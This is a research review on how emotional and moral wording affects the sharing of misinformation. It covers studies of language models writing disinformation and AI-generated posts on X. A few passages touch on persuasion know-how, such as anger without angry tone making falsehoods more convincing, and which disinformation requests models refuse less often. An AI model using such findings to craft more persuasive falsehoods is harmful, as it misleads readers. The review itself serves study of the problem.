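While McLoughlin and colleagues measured the reaction to a post, earlier research measured the words in it, which are closer to what a writer or a language model controls. For *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used one word list for morality and another for emotion, and called a word "moral-emotional" if it appeared on both, as "hate" does.

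Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 19% more expected retweets for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change (incidence rate ratios of 1.19, 1.17 and 1.24). The ratios multiply with each word, so at the average of 1.20, three such words would be associated with about 73% more retweets ($1.2^3 \approx 1.73$). Words that were only moral or only emotional had weaker and less consistent effects. For gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words were also more strongly associated with retweets by users on the author's own political side than by users on the other side.

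Brady and colleagues did not check whether the tweets were true. Their result could explain how wording helps a false post spread, but not why it would help false posts more than true ones.

In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced the original results from the same data, then applied the method to six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in only two of the six, those about COVID-19 and the Mueller report into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. For COVID-19, the effect disappeared once Burton and colleagues controlled for features such as the number of followers. In tweets about the #MeToo movement against sexual abuse, each moral-emotional word was associated with about 9% fewer retweets.

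They also tested a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appear in a tweet. A higher count predicted more retweets in four of the six collections. In five of the six, the count predicted retweets better than moral-emotional words did on their own.

The letter Z is not a plausible reason for people to share a tweet, so the test shows that a statistically significant correlation is weak evidence of a cause when a dataset has tens of thousands of tweets. In a dataset that large, almost anything may correlate with retweets for some unrelated reason. Tweet length could be one such reason, because longer tweets contain more Zs and more moral-emotional words. If people prefer longer tweets, both counts will appear to increase sharing.

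The failures to find the effect are less informative than "two out of six" suggests. One collection contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it is poorly suited to studying why tweets become popular. Another, on the Women's March, had only 3,778 tweets, and the original estimate of 1.20 falls well within its confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.38. The #MeToo result is harder to dismiss because that collection had 151,035 tweets.

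Two of the five original researchers and two others replied with more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). They ran a preregistered repeat of the study and found a 15% increase in sharing per moral-emotional word. They then combined all available results (27 studies from five laboratories, with about 4.8 million observations) and estimated the increase at 12%, with a confidence interval of 6% to 19%. The effect also appeared when they used GPT-3.5 instead of word lists to identify moral-emotional content.

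This largely settles whether the correlation exists on average. It does not answer the objection about causes, because combining 27 correlations only makes the estimate of the correlation more precise. Burton and colleagues had already argued that registering a plan in advance would not be enough, and recommended experiments alongside the social media data.

*Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), another re-examination, used the small language model GPT-4.1-nano to label the moral content of tweets in all nine collections from the two original papers. Moral content predicted more retweets in seven of them, often with ratios above 2. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the effect is much larger when moral content is measured better.

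That comparison seems unsound. Most of its word-list figures for Burton and colleagues' data are for moral-emotional words, while those for Brady and colleagues' data are for words that are moral but not emotional. The model was also only slightly more accurate than word lists at detecting moral content, agreeing with human labels 72% of the time compared with 68% to 70%. A simpler explanation for the larger ratios is that they compare tweets with and without moral content, which is a bigger difference than one extra word.

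The average also hides differences between topics. On Chinese social media, *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed an individual. When they blamed a system of government or administration, the effect weakened and could reverse. On topics where people blamed both, fearful posts spread further, but moral-emotional language could reduce a post's spread.

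### Experiments on readers' own emotions

None of the social media data show what readers felt. In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked 409 people about their current emotions before showing them true and false headlines. For a wide range of emotions, people who reported feeling them more strongly believed more of the false headlines but not more of the true ones.

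Mood can be correlated with belief without causing it, so Martel and colleagues also ran experiments, with 3,884 participants in total. Participants told to rely on emotion when judging headlines believed more false ones than those told to rely on reason or given neither instruction. This suggests that relying on emotion makes people easier to fool. However, the experiments varied how people judged the headlines rather than how emotional the headlines were, and they measured belief rather than sharing.

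Emotional language can also reduce belief in false claims, as it did in work by Phillips and colleagues that McLoughlin and colleagues cite. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* (2023), a survey of psychological research, describes a similar finding by Deng and Chau, in which readers became sceptical of news containing angry expressions. The survey suggests that successful disinformation must make readers angry without sounding angry. In the bread example, "A bakery knew its loaves were poisoning children" might work better than "I am FURIOUS about this bakery!!!"

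Anger and disgust, the two parts of outrage, may also have different effects. *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments in China by Jiang, Yu, Guo and Peng. In the first, 223 people read 24 false headlines about acts ranging from neutral to seriously wrong. They were more willing to share headlines about more serious wrongdoing, especially after rating how moral the events were. That seems to conflict with Effron and colleagues' finding, but judging whether an official behaved badly is different from judging whether it is wrong to share a lie about him.

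In the second experiment, 116 students read 18 false headlines, each labelled as coming from a source of high or low credibility. The researchers asked some students to rate their anger, some to rate their disgust and others to do a neutral task. Students who rated their anger were more willing than the other two groups to share headlines from sources of low credibility. Rating disgust made no difference compared with the neutral task. Because every headline was false, the experiment couldn't test whether anger increases the sharing of false headlines more than true ones.

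In the third experiment, 63 students wrote about a memory that made them intensely angry, then said how willing they were to share 36 headlines, this time including true ones as well as false. The researchers used a drift-diffusion model to separate caution from the ability to distinguish true headlines from false ones. Anger made the students decide faster and with less caution, but did not change that ability.

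### What a drift-diffusion model measures

A drift-diffusion model treats a reader's decision as a walk that starts somewhere between two lines, "share" and "don't share". Each piece of evidence, such as a familiar name or a doubtful detail, moves her towards one of the lines, with some random variation, and she decides when she reaches either one.

Three numbers matter most. The drift, $v$, is how strongly the evidence pushes her towards sharing, and it is negative if the evidence pushes her away. The threshold, $a$, is the distance between the lines, so a larger value means more caution. The starting point captures any inclination she has before considering the evidence. Researchers estimate all three from people's choices and how long each choice took. If the reader starts halfway between the lines and the wobble has a standard size, the probability that she shares is

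$$P(\text{share}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-va}}$$

Suppose a reader usually declines to share stories, but less firmly when they are true (drift $v = -0.5$) than when they are false ($v = -1$). Suppose also that anger lowers her threshold from 2 to 1 without changing either drift.

| | Calm reader ($a = 2$) | Angry reader ($a = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the true story | 27% | 38% |
| Shares the false story | 12% | 27% |
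| True minus false | 15 points | 11 points |

She shares more of both because she sometimes reaches the "share" line by chance before the evidence moves her away from it. Her ability to tell the stories apart, which is the difference between the drifts, hasn't changed, but the gap between how often she shares each kind has narrowed. So anger can help falsehoods more than truths even if it leaves people's judgement intact, by giving them less time to use that judgement.

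A lower threshold can also reduce sharing. If the evidence favours sharing ($v = 1$), the same change lowers the probability of sharing from 88% to 73%, because the reader more often reaches "don't share" by chance. The prediction that a lower threshold increases sharing therefore depends on people declining most of what they see.

An emotional post could also shift the reader's starting point. *Drift Diffusion Model to understand (mis)information sharing dynamic in complex networks* (Alvarez-Zuzek, Grujic and Gallotti, 2024) applied the model to existing data on online sharing and found that people had a stronger instinctive inclination to share misleading news, but that rational thinking curbed it considerably. In the walk, such a reader starts nearer the "share" line, then moves away from it as she weighs the evidence. Anger that lowers her threshold would be particularly unhelpful here,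 because she would often decide before the evidence had much effect.

The evidence that anger lowers the threshold is limited. It comes from 63 students tested at one point in time, and their anger came from personal memories, not from the headlines. Anger at a headline may work differently, because the reader can act on it by sharing the story. Jiang and colleagues also measured only willingness to share.

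### A slanted story about the Romanian economy

*Fake News Going Viral* (Corbu, Bârgăoanu and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing emotional framing by presenting the same event in different ways. In the summer of 2018, the researchers showed each of 813 adults in Romania one of seven versions of a short news story about the country's 7% economic growth in 2017. They then asked how likely participants were to share the story, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how angry, fearful, content and enthusiastic it made them feel.

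| Version of the story | Average willingness to share | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, 7% growth | 2.62 | 3.59 | 4.13 |
| True figure, praising the government | 2.23 | 4.04 | 4.41 |
| True figure, calling the growth artificial and dangerous | 3.24 | 4.38 | 4.97 |
| False figure of 14% growth, praising the government | 2.42 | 4.12 | 4.53 |
| False figure of a 7% fall, blaming the government | 2.87 | 4.49 | 5.35 |
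| Satire, true figure | 2.67 | 4.47 | 4.85 |
| Parody, altered facts | 2.65 | 4.53 | 5.38 |

Only the negative story with the true figure differed significantly from the neutral one in willingness to share, by about 0.6 points (p = 0.021). Since the researchers compared six versions with the neutral one, a result this strong could fairly easily arise by chance.

Corbu and colleagues then used mediation analysis to test whether anger and fear explained the difference. This method multiplies the story's effect on an emotion by the relationship between that emotion and willingness to share. The negative story raised anger by 0.79 points, and each extra point of anger went with 0.11 points more willingness to share, so anger accounts for about $0.79 \times 0.11$, or 0.09 points. The same calculation for fear gives about 0.10 points.

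Corbu and colleagues conclude that anger "fully mediates" the effect because the rest of it was not statistically significant once they accounted for anger. But the effect through anger (0.09) is only about 15% of the total effect on sharing in that analysis (0.58), so most of the total remains unexplained. The link between anger and sharing is also only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the stories but not the emotions.

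The results in the table are another reason to doubt that anger was decisive. The false negative story and the parody made people at least as angry and fearful as the slanted true story did, but people were not significantly more willing to share them. Corbu and colleagues suggest that readers may have noticed the deception or already known the real figure, and may not have considered humour worth sharing as a news story. Anger may increase sharing only when a story also seems believable or worth telling.

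### What fear and positive emotions do

Fear has received less attention than anger in these studies, although it may matter as much. Sun and Xie (2026), in *Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing?*, combined 31 studies of five mental shortcuts people use to decide whether to share. Anxiety had the strongest correlation with sharing misinformation (0.34). This conflicts with the Twitter rumour data, in which fearful replies were associated with narrower spread. One possible reason is that the effect depends on the reader's existing views. In research by Ali and colleagues, described in the 2023 survey, fear mainly led people who were already sceptical of vaccines to share false anti-vaccine claims, while anger had this effect on people with no firm position.

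Positive emotion can also be associated with wider sharing. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* examined 243,567 tweets about COVID-19 science and found that joyful tweets had 25.6% more retweets than those with no particular emotion. In the tweets Brady and colleagues collected on same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. Many of these tweets were celebratory, and some used the hashtag #lovewins. In the climate change tweets, only negative words were associated with more retweets. Sadness was associated with fewer retweets on all three topics.

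*Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* examined tweets about same-sex marriage and the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri. It found that negative language spread more than positive language after both positive and negative political events, so the mood of the conversation doesn't fully explain the difference. The study scored all emotional language, whereas Brady and colleagues counted only emotional words that were also moral, which may be why the two studies disagree about same-sex marriage.

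The evidence on positive emotion is much weaker for false claims. The Romanian experiment was designed to test the effect of positive emotion, but its stories praising the government barely made people happier. Enthusiasm averaged 2.27 for the neutral story and 2.48 for the positive one with the true figure, and contentment rose only from 2.52 to 2.60. Praise for a government may be a poor way to make people happy. The same positive story also raised anger from 3.59 to 4.04, although that increase may be due to chance. People were slightly less willing to share it, but this is little evidence of how they would treat a falsehood that did make them happy.

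## Whether language models write falsehoods more emotionally

People, not language models, wrote the posts and headlines in the sharing studies described so far. Models could make false content more emotional in three ways: they might comply more often with requests for emotional falsehoods than for unemotional ones, add emotion that nobody asked for, or add more emotion to false claims than to true ones.

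Each possibility needs a different comparison. A researcher could ask a model for the neutral and fearful versions of the liver claim and count how often it refuses each. To see whether the model adds emotion without being asked, she would request a post about the claim without mentioning emotion, then compare it with what people write about the same claim. She would also need posts about the true claim about stale bread to test whether falsehood makes a difference. The table gives invented counts of emotional words per 100 words for people and two models.

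| Claim | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (stale bread) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| False (liver damage) | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| False minus true | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Model A adds two emotional words to each claim, so it writes more emotionally than people do whether the claim is true or false. Model B adds emotion only to the false claim. A researcher who looked only at false claims would get 8 for both models and could not tell them apart.

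It also matters whether the emotion is in the request or in the output, since a polite request can produce a terrifying post. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) uses "emotional prompting" for research on how fear, anger or urgency in the output can make generated misinformation more persuasive. Vinay and colleagues use the phrase for the tone of the request. They checked the posts from their four OpenAI models, from 2022 and 2023, for falsehood but not for emotion.

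### Emotion in human-written misinformation

Misinformation written by people tends to be more emotional than factual text, at least about health. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), cites a systematic review in which 14 of 15 studies found this difference. Language models learn from human writing, so the falsehoods they write could also be more emotional.

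A count of studies shows that the difference is consistent, but not how large it is or whether falsehood causes it. True and false health texts often come from different kinds of writers, and a public health agency may write calmly about any subject.

The difference may also depend on text length. *FakeSpotter* (2026) describes a tool for detecting misinformation that is likely to go viral. Emotional loading and turning points in the story were the strongest signs of misinformation in long texts, while internal contradictions and treating a correlation as a cause were the strongest in short texts. References to supporting evidence were the best guide to whether a text was true. Most studies of AI writing use short texts, where emotion may be a weaker sign of falsehood.

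### Willingness to write emotional falsehoods

No study appears to have directly tested whether models comply more readily when the requested falsehood is emotional. The most useful refusal rates come from *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sent 2,200 requests for content about British elections to 13 models released between February 2019 (GPT-2) and April 2024 (Llama 3). Half the requests were for false voting information, such as a changed election date, and half were for invented claims about Members of Parliament. The researchers varied the topic, the target and the political side of the supposed author, but not the emotion.

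The models refused or evaded requests about MPs and requests about voting at similar rates, 29.9% and 28.2%. They openly refused 12.4% of requests about MPs and 6.8% of those about voting. Another 17.5% and 21.4% of answers were evasive, meaning that they did not openly refuse but were more neutral than the request or opposed to it. The open refusals alone might suggest that emotion makes models more cautious, since scandals about politicians are probably more emotional than voting rules.

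Even these totals overstate how cautious the models were. The five oldest models produced 83.5% of all evasive or incoherent answers, probably because they were bad at following instructions. Only Llama 2 (July 2023), Gemini 1.0 Pro (December 2023) and Gemma (February 2024) openly refused more than 10% of requests in any category.

Those three models' refusals did not clearly follow how emotional the claims were. They were more likely to refuse claims that an MP had colluded with China or been arrested for drug possession than claims about misused campaign funds or a new nuclear power station, but misused funds could make readers just as angry. Among the voting claims, the ones about voter identification drew the most refusals, although a claim that a library card counts as identification is not very frightening. The supposed author's politics had a more consistent effect, as all three models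 were much more likely to refuse when the author was right-wing.

A direct test would keep the claim, target and politics the same and request neutral, fearful and angry versions. It would be most informative for models that refuse often. If a model already writes 98% of the neutral falsehoods requested, asking for emotion can raise that rate by at most two percentage points.

Refusals can also distort studies of the writing itself. If a model refuses the most inflammatory requests, a researcher who scores only the finished texts will find them fairly calm, even if the model writes very emotionally whenever it complies with an inflammatory request.

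### Emotion that nobody asked for

The best evidence on whether models add emotion without being asked comes from a very old model, davinci-002, a 2022 version of GPT-3. In *Synthetic Lies*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared its text with human-written misinformation about COVID-19. They chose 250 representative items from a set of 12,408 and reduced each to its basic story, purpose and evidence. The model then wrote a news item and a social media post from each summary. The summaries left out the original wording, so any extra emotion came from the model or from the story itself.

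Zhou and colleagues used a word list to count emotional words. The table shows how much more often these words appeared in the AI texts than in the human originals. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Type of word | AI posts | AI news items |
|---|---|---|
| All emotional words | +46%* | +27%* |
| Positive emotion | +64%* | +21% |
| Negative emotion | +30%* | +30% |
| Anxiety | +107%* | +20% |
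| Anger | +7% | +43% |
| Sadness | +18% | +14% |

The model added emotion, especially to posts, but the increase in anger could have been due to chance. This matters because there is better evidence that anger increases sharing than there is for most other emotions. Positive words increased more than negative ones in posts, which doesn't fit the idea that models fill falsehoods with outrage. Anxiety words doubled, but they may have been rare in the human posts. If 1 word in 200 expressed anxiety there, doubling that rate would add only about half a word to a 90-word post.

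The human texts may also have been unusually calm. One "human-created" post in the paper reports that a photo of an embracing couple has circulated with a claim that it shows two Italian doctors who died of COVID-19. The model's version expresses "great sadness" and offers condolences to the families. The human text reads like a fact-checker's description of the rumour. Zhou and colleagues removed posts by professional fact-checkers that corrected a claim, but one of their three collections came from the fact-checking organisation Poynter, so other descriptions like this may have remained. If many did, the human texts are less emotional partly because some of them describe falsehoods instead of asserting them.

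Some of the AI texts were not misinformation either. One was a warning about false COVID-19 advice, with a recommendation to wash hands. A few others cast doubt on the claim they were supposed to present.

When the researchers read the texts closely, they found no clear difference in tone. Both people and the model could sound personal and emotional. The more obvious difference was that the model had added details, such as researchers' names, statistics or a vivid account of an attack, in 339 of the 500 AI texts. As with the lunchbox sentence, a word list may miss the emotion in such details.

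Calm falsehoods may be harder for software to catch. Zhou and colleagues tested another team's COVID-19 misinformation detector, which missed 27 of 500 AI texts and 2 of 500 human ones. The AI texts it missed tended to sound more official and less emotional than those it caught.

### Emotional and moral appeals in newer models

A more recent comparison found a large difference in emotion, though not in false content. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared donation appeals for cancer charities written by people and by gpt-4.5-preview, an OpenAI model from February 2025. The human writers were 16 people with academic training in behavioural science in the first study, and 164 members of the public in the second, who competed for a bonus for raising the most money. The researchers invited both the people and the model to use emotional language and told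 them to avoid false claims.

The model used more emotional words than either group of people, by 1.11 and 1.02 standard deviations. If the scores for people and the model follow bell curves with the same spread, a difference of 1.11 means a randomly chosen AI appeal would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 78% of the time. The model also used more moral language, by 0.86 and 1.09 standard deviations.

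As with GPT-3, much of the extra emotion was positive. The AI and human appeals did not differ significantly in negative tone. But hopeful language suits a cancer charity, so the same model might be much more negative when writing about a crime or a corrupt official. The second study is also not fully independent, because it compared new human appeals with the AI appeals from the first study.

People gave slightly more in response to the AI appeals. Each participant could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among six charities. In the first study, the average AI appeal received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human appeal 12.7%. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Caffier and colleagues suggest that emotional and moral wording may have helped, but they did not test this. The AI and human appeals differed even more in word length, by more than two standard deviations, and the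 AI appeals had a more varied vocabulary. The extra donations could come from any of these features.

This model was allowed to use emotional language, so the result doesn't show what it would do by default. Chen and colleagues told models to add emotion, which tests what models can do on request. Google DeepMind has measured how often a chatbot appeals to fear and guilt without being asked to, which is closer to default behavior.

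Moral language matters here because, on average, it has a modest but fairly consistent link with sharing. In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) scored moral words in 134,136 AI-written attacks on press releases from ten American defence and research agencies. For each of 972 releases, GPT-4 (June 2023 version), Gemma 2 9B (June 2024) and Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) each wrote one press statement and one social media post with each of 23 persuasive techniques.

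The word list covers five moral values. GPT-4's moral words were 32% care, 26% loyalty, 26% authority, 12% fairness and 4% purity. Care was also the most common value in Gemma 2's moral words, and loyalty was the most common in Llama 3.1's. Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's attacks mainly trigger emotional responses about protection, trust in authority and group loyalty.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since nobody measured readers' responses. Like the emotion scores for the Twitter rumours, the percentages show only the mix of moral words, not how many there were. The researchers also counted only words for moral virtues, such as protecting people, so they missed the words for cruelty and betrayal that outraged writers are likely to use.

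The mix of moral words in GPT-4's appeals to fear was almost identical to the average for all 23 techniques. Care made up 31% instead of 32%, and no other value differed by more than a percentage point. Either GPT-4 wrote nearly the same way when appealing to fear, or the word list could not detect the difference.

Kao and colleagues asked for a forceful tone, so the attacks cannot show what models do by default. The researchers also did not score human-written attacks or the original press releases. Words about protection are common in writing about defence, so the subject may explain why care ranked so highly. An attack on a press release can also be manipulative without containing a false claim.

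### Falsehoods and truths from the same model

There also appears to be no direct test of whether models add more emotion to false claims than to true ones. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) made nearly the right comparison in *Beyond Belief* but did not measure emotion. They had Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) and Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) write about the same topics in response to neutral requests and requests for misinformation. For each model and topic, they compared 18 to 20 neutral texts with 27 to 34 that were meant to mislead.

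The misleading texts were much vaguer. They contained phrases such as "many residents", "local officials" and "in recent months" between 0.90 and 1.68 times per paragraph on average, depending on the topic. The neutral texts contained none of the listed phrases. The misleading texts also used shorter words in most comparisons.

Surprisingly, the neutral texts contained no such phrases, even though "local officials" is common in ordinary news. The models may have answered the neutral requests with a different kind of text, such as a general explanation instead of a news report. In that case, some of the difference in vagueness would come from the format.

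One model could show both this vagueness and the extra detail that Zhou and colleagues found, because the two studies made different comparisons. GPT-3 gave more detail than people did when writing the same falsehoods, while the newer models were vaguer when asked to mislead than when asked to write neutrally. The requests to GPT-3 also included a specific story, which may have made it easier to add names and numbers.

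Language models asked for misinformation do not always produce false claims. Kanaan and colleagues checked 150 texts from a separate, larger collection by four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B). They judged 114 true, 28 impossible to verify, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. GPT-4o-mini had already selected these texts as credible and likely to spread, which may have favoured true ones. Vague wording may also explain why none were verifiably false, because it is hard to prove that "many residents" are not worried about something.

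A test of emotion in AI falsehoods would therefore have to check that the texts are false. Otherwise, it would measure how models respond to a request for misinformation, which may be quite different from how they write a specific false claim.

### Ratings of simulated feelings

The newest evidence compares true and false claims directly, but language models did not write the claims. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) gave four small models 1,000 false and 1,000 true headlines from fact-checking sites. The models were Llama 4 Scout (April 2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) and GPT-5.4 mini (2026).

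The researchers asked each model to imagine being capable of emotions and rate its reaction to each headline on six scales, such as angry to calm and fearful to fearless. Each scale had a negative, a neutral and a positive option. Models can favour an option because of its place in a list, so the researchers ran each question six times with the options in different orders and kept a rating only if at least four runs agreed.

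Each headline appeared in two separate conversations, once without a label and once with a label giving the fact-checkers' verdict. The table combines the ratings from all four models on all six scales.

| Headlines | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, no label | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| False, labelled false | 13% | 20% | 68% |
| True, no label | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| True, labelled true | 44% | 26% | 30% |

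Without labels, every model rated false headlines more negatively than true ones on every scale. This doesn't establish that models treat falsehoods more emotionally, because people wrote the headlines and the researchers did not match the true and false ones by subject. If the false ones were more alarming, a model could rate them more negatively without detecting that they were false.

Labelling a false headline as false turned the ratings from mostly negative to mostly positive for Llama, Claude and GPT, except that GPT's mood ratings all became neutral. Claude's "confident" ratings, for example, rose from 22% to 99.6%. Nemotron's ratings changed less and stayed mostly negative or neutral. Its mood ratings became more negative. Labelling true headlines as true made little difference to any model's ratings.

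The positive ratings could reflect relief, since someone who learns that a frightening story is untrue has less reason to be afraid. But AlDahoul and colleagues point out that the models may have reproduced the kind of language that usually follows the words "confirmed false".

A rating describes a reaction to a text, while a written claim is a text that other people react to, and the two can have opposite emotional tones. A model that writes the liver claim on request may have all the information it needs to recognise the claim as false, like the models that saw a "false" label and mostly chose calm and confident ratings. It could still write the terrifying lunchbox version if that suited the request. So the ratings cannot show whether models write falsehoods more emotionally, or even more negatively.

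Suitable texts for a direct test already exist. According to Williams and colleagues, Spitale and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model first released in 2020, for both accurate tweets and disinformation on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. It fulfilled 99 of 101 requests for accurate tweets and 80 of 102 for disinformation. The study also used tweets by real people. Scoring all the tweets for emotion would put real numbers in the table of people and models at the start of this section, although the test would need repeating with current models.

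## AI-generated falsehoods flagged on X

Testing a model shows what it can write, but not what people will post or share. The best evidence on AI-generated falsehoods that people posted comes from X, formerly Twitter. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) compared 6,024 AI-generated misleading posts with 76,052 other misleading posts. The AI-generated posts were less negative but spread further. Most were pictures or videos, so they are only indirect evidence about text.

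### How Community Notes works

The posts came from Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system. R Street (2026), an American think tank, explains that volunteers write short, sourced notes correcting posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under the post only if enough raters with different political perspectives agree that it is helpful.

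Suppose someone posts an AI-generated picture of a child in hospital with the caption "She ate bread from the fridge". A volunteer might add a note saying the picture is AI-generated and linking to medical advice about bread. If only raters on one political side find the note helpful, it stays hidden.

Researchers therefore get thousands of posts that people with different views agree are misleading. But the need for agreement filters out falsehoods that divide raters politically, which may include those that cause the most outrage. Many other falsehoods never get a public note. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, sampled high-engagement false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024, and only 10% had a public note. Users also delete some posts. In a study of 264,600 posts, described by the University of Rochester, users were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was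 public.

### The first AI images to go viral

In *The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024), Corsi, Marino and Wong used Community Notes to find 566 tweets with AI-generated images or videos from December 2022 to September 2023. (The paper's summary says 556.) The tweets had more than 1.5 billion views in total. The number of tweets jumped in March 2023 after the release of Midjourney V5, an image generator that people used to make pictures of Donald Trump being arrested and Pope Francis in a puffer jacket.

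Most of the tweets seemed harmless, although Corsi and colleagues did not formally measure harm. The two most viewed contained images of Elon Musk (77 million views) and an imaginary Netflix restaurant (69 million). About 59% of the tweets were non-political. (Another passage in the paper gives 77%, perhaps a mix-up with the share of viral tweets that contained images.) Videos were more often political (58%), and many were deepfakes that smeared or supported politicians.

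Corsi and colleagues report that non-political tweets were significantly more likely to go viral, meaning they got unusually many views for the poster's following. The difference looks small, since non-political tweets made up 64% of viral tweets and 59% of the whole collection. But political tweets had higher median views. The study couldn't show whether AI helped any of the tweets spread, because it had no comparison group of tweets without AI content.

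### Finding the AI-generated posts

Drolsbach and colleagues had such a comparison group. They collected 94,343 helpful notes on 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025. They used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, to classify each note by whether it referred to AI-generated content. They counted a post as AI-generated if at least one of its notes did.

To check these labels, three trained people chose from each of 100 pairs the post that seemed more likely to be AI-generated. Their choices matched the labels 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

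The first version of the study, which had 4,577 AI-generated posts out of 91,452, reported a weaker result. People rated 75% of the posts labelled AI-generated as AI-generated, along with 22% of the others, and their kappa was only 0.322. The better figures in the revision may partly reflect an easier test, because people choosing from a pair can often tell which picture looks more artificial even if they would be unsure about either on its own.

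Images appeared in 54% of the AI-generated posts and videos in 33%, compared with 43% and 26% of the others. That leaves few AI-generated posts that could be only text written by a model. Notes are also a poor way to find such text. A note on the liver claim would explain that the claim is false, but the note's author would probably not know whether a person or a model wrote the claim. Any AI-written falsehoods in the data are therefore likely to be in the comparison group.

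AI-written text may be rare on X. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, examined 24.7 million tweets about the 2024 US election. Their software identified about 12% of images and 1.4% of texts as AI-generated. The 1.4% may be too high, because if the software wrongly flags 1 in 100 human-written tweets, most of the tweets it flags are false alarms.

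### Less negative, but only slightly more positive

Gemma 3 also rated the tone of each post, using both the text and any pictures or video.

| Tone | AI-generated posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 12% | 10% |
| Neutral | 27% | 18% |
| Negative | 61% | 72% |

Most of the AI-generated posts were negative, but more of them were neutral or positive than among the other posts. Drolsbach and colleagues describe them as more positive, though the difference in neutral posts was larger. Topic may explain some of this, since a fake picture of a celebrity is less likely to be alarming than a false story about a vaccine. Entertainment was the topic of 19% of AI-generated posts and 10% of the others, while health accounted for 4% and 11%.

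The human check on tone compared only positive posts with negative ones, so it did not test the neutral category, where much of the difference between the groups lies.

The percentages also depend heavily on how the researchers assigned the labels. The first version of the study rated a sample of 3,000 posts. It labeled 24% of AI-generated posts positive, compared with 16% of the others, and 43% negative, compared with 51% of the others. AI-generated posts were more often positive and less often negative than the others in both versions, but the share of AI-generated posts rated positive fell by half in the revision.

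### How much further the AI-generated posts spread

AI-generated posts averaged 1,621 reposts and the others averaged 1,387. Differences in topic, audience or the use of video could explain some of that gap, so the researchers controlled for them using negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely.

The simplest model for counts, called Poisson regression, assumes that the variance equals the average. Here the average was about 1,400 reposts, but a few hugely popular posts pushed the variance to about 10 million. A Poisson model would treat many chance differences between such posts as real. The negative binomial model has an extra parameter that allows for the larger variance. For reposts, it is in effect

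$$\log(\text{expected reposts}) = b_0 + 0.148\,A + 0.235\,N + 0.135\,P + c$$

Here $A$ is 1 for an AI-generated post, $N$ for a negative post and $P$ for a positive one, and each is otherwise 0. A neutral post therefore has 0 for both $N$ and $P$. The term $c$ covers topic, media type, believability, harmfulness, the month and features of the account, such as its age and number of followers. Effects that add on the logarithmic scale multiply the number of reposts, so AI generation multiplies that number by $e^{0.148}$, or about 1.16.

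| Outcome | Simple difference for AI-generated posts | Difference after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | +16.9% | +15.9% |
| Likes | +47.8% | +19.3% |
| Impressions (views) | +40.2% | +12.3% |

The controls barely changed the advantage in reposts but cut it by more than half for likes and impressions. In the first version of the study, AI-generated posts had 10.8% more reposts, 34.2% more likes and 10.3% more impressions after controls. The advantage for AI-generated posts is therefore fairly consistent, but its size is less certain, especially for likes.

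A larger following does not explain the advantage, because the accounts behind AI-generated posts averaged 596,041 followers, compared with 881,884 for the others. Both averages are high, and a few very large accounts dominate them. The paper's first version described the accounts behind AI-generated posts as smaller but gave them the higher average. The revision removes this contradiction.

It's less clear that people who saw the AI-generated posts were more inclined to repost them. Dividing average reposts by average impressions gives about 5.8 reposts per 10,000 views for AI-generated posts and 6.9 for the others. With the controlled estimates, the rate is about 3% higher for AI-generated posts. Reposts also create views, so these calculations can't completely separate people's willingness to repost from how often they saw the posts. But most of the AI-generated posts' advantage in reposts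 goes along with their higher number of views.

### Whether tone explains the advantage

Suppose a neutral post without AI content can expect 1,000 reposts. The model predicts these numbers for posts that differ only in tone and AI generation:

| Tone | Not AI-generated | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,000 | 1,159 |
| Positive | 1,145 | 1,327 |
| Negative | 1,265 | 1,466 |

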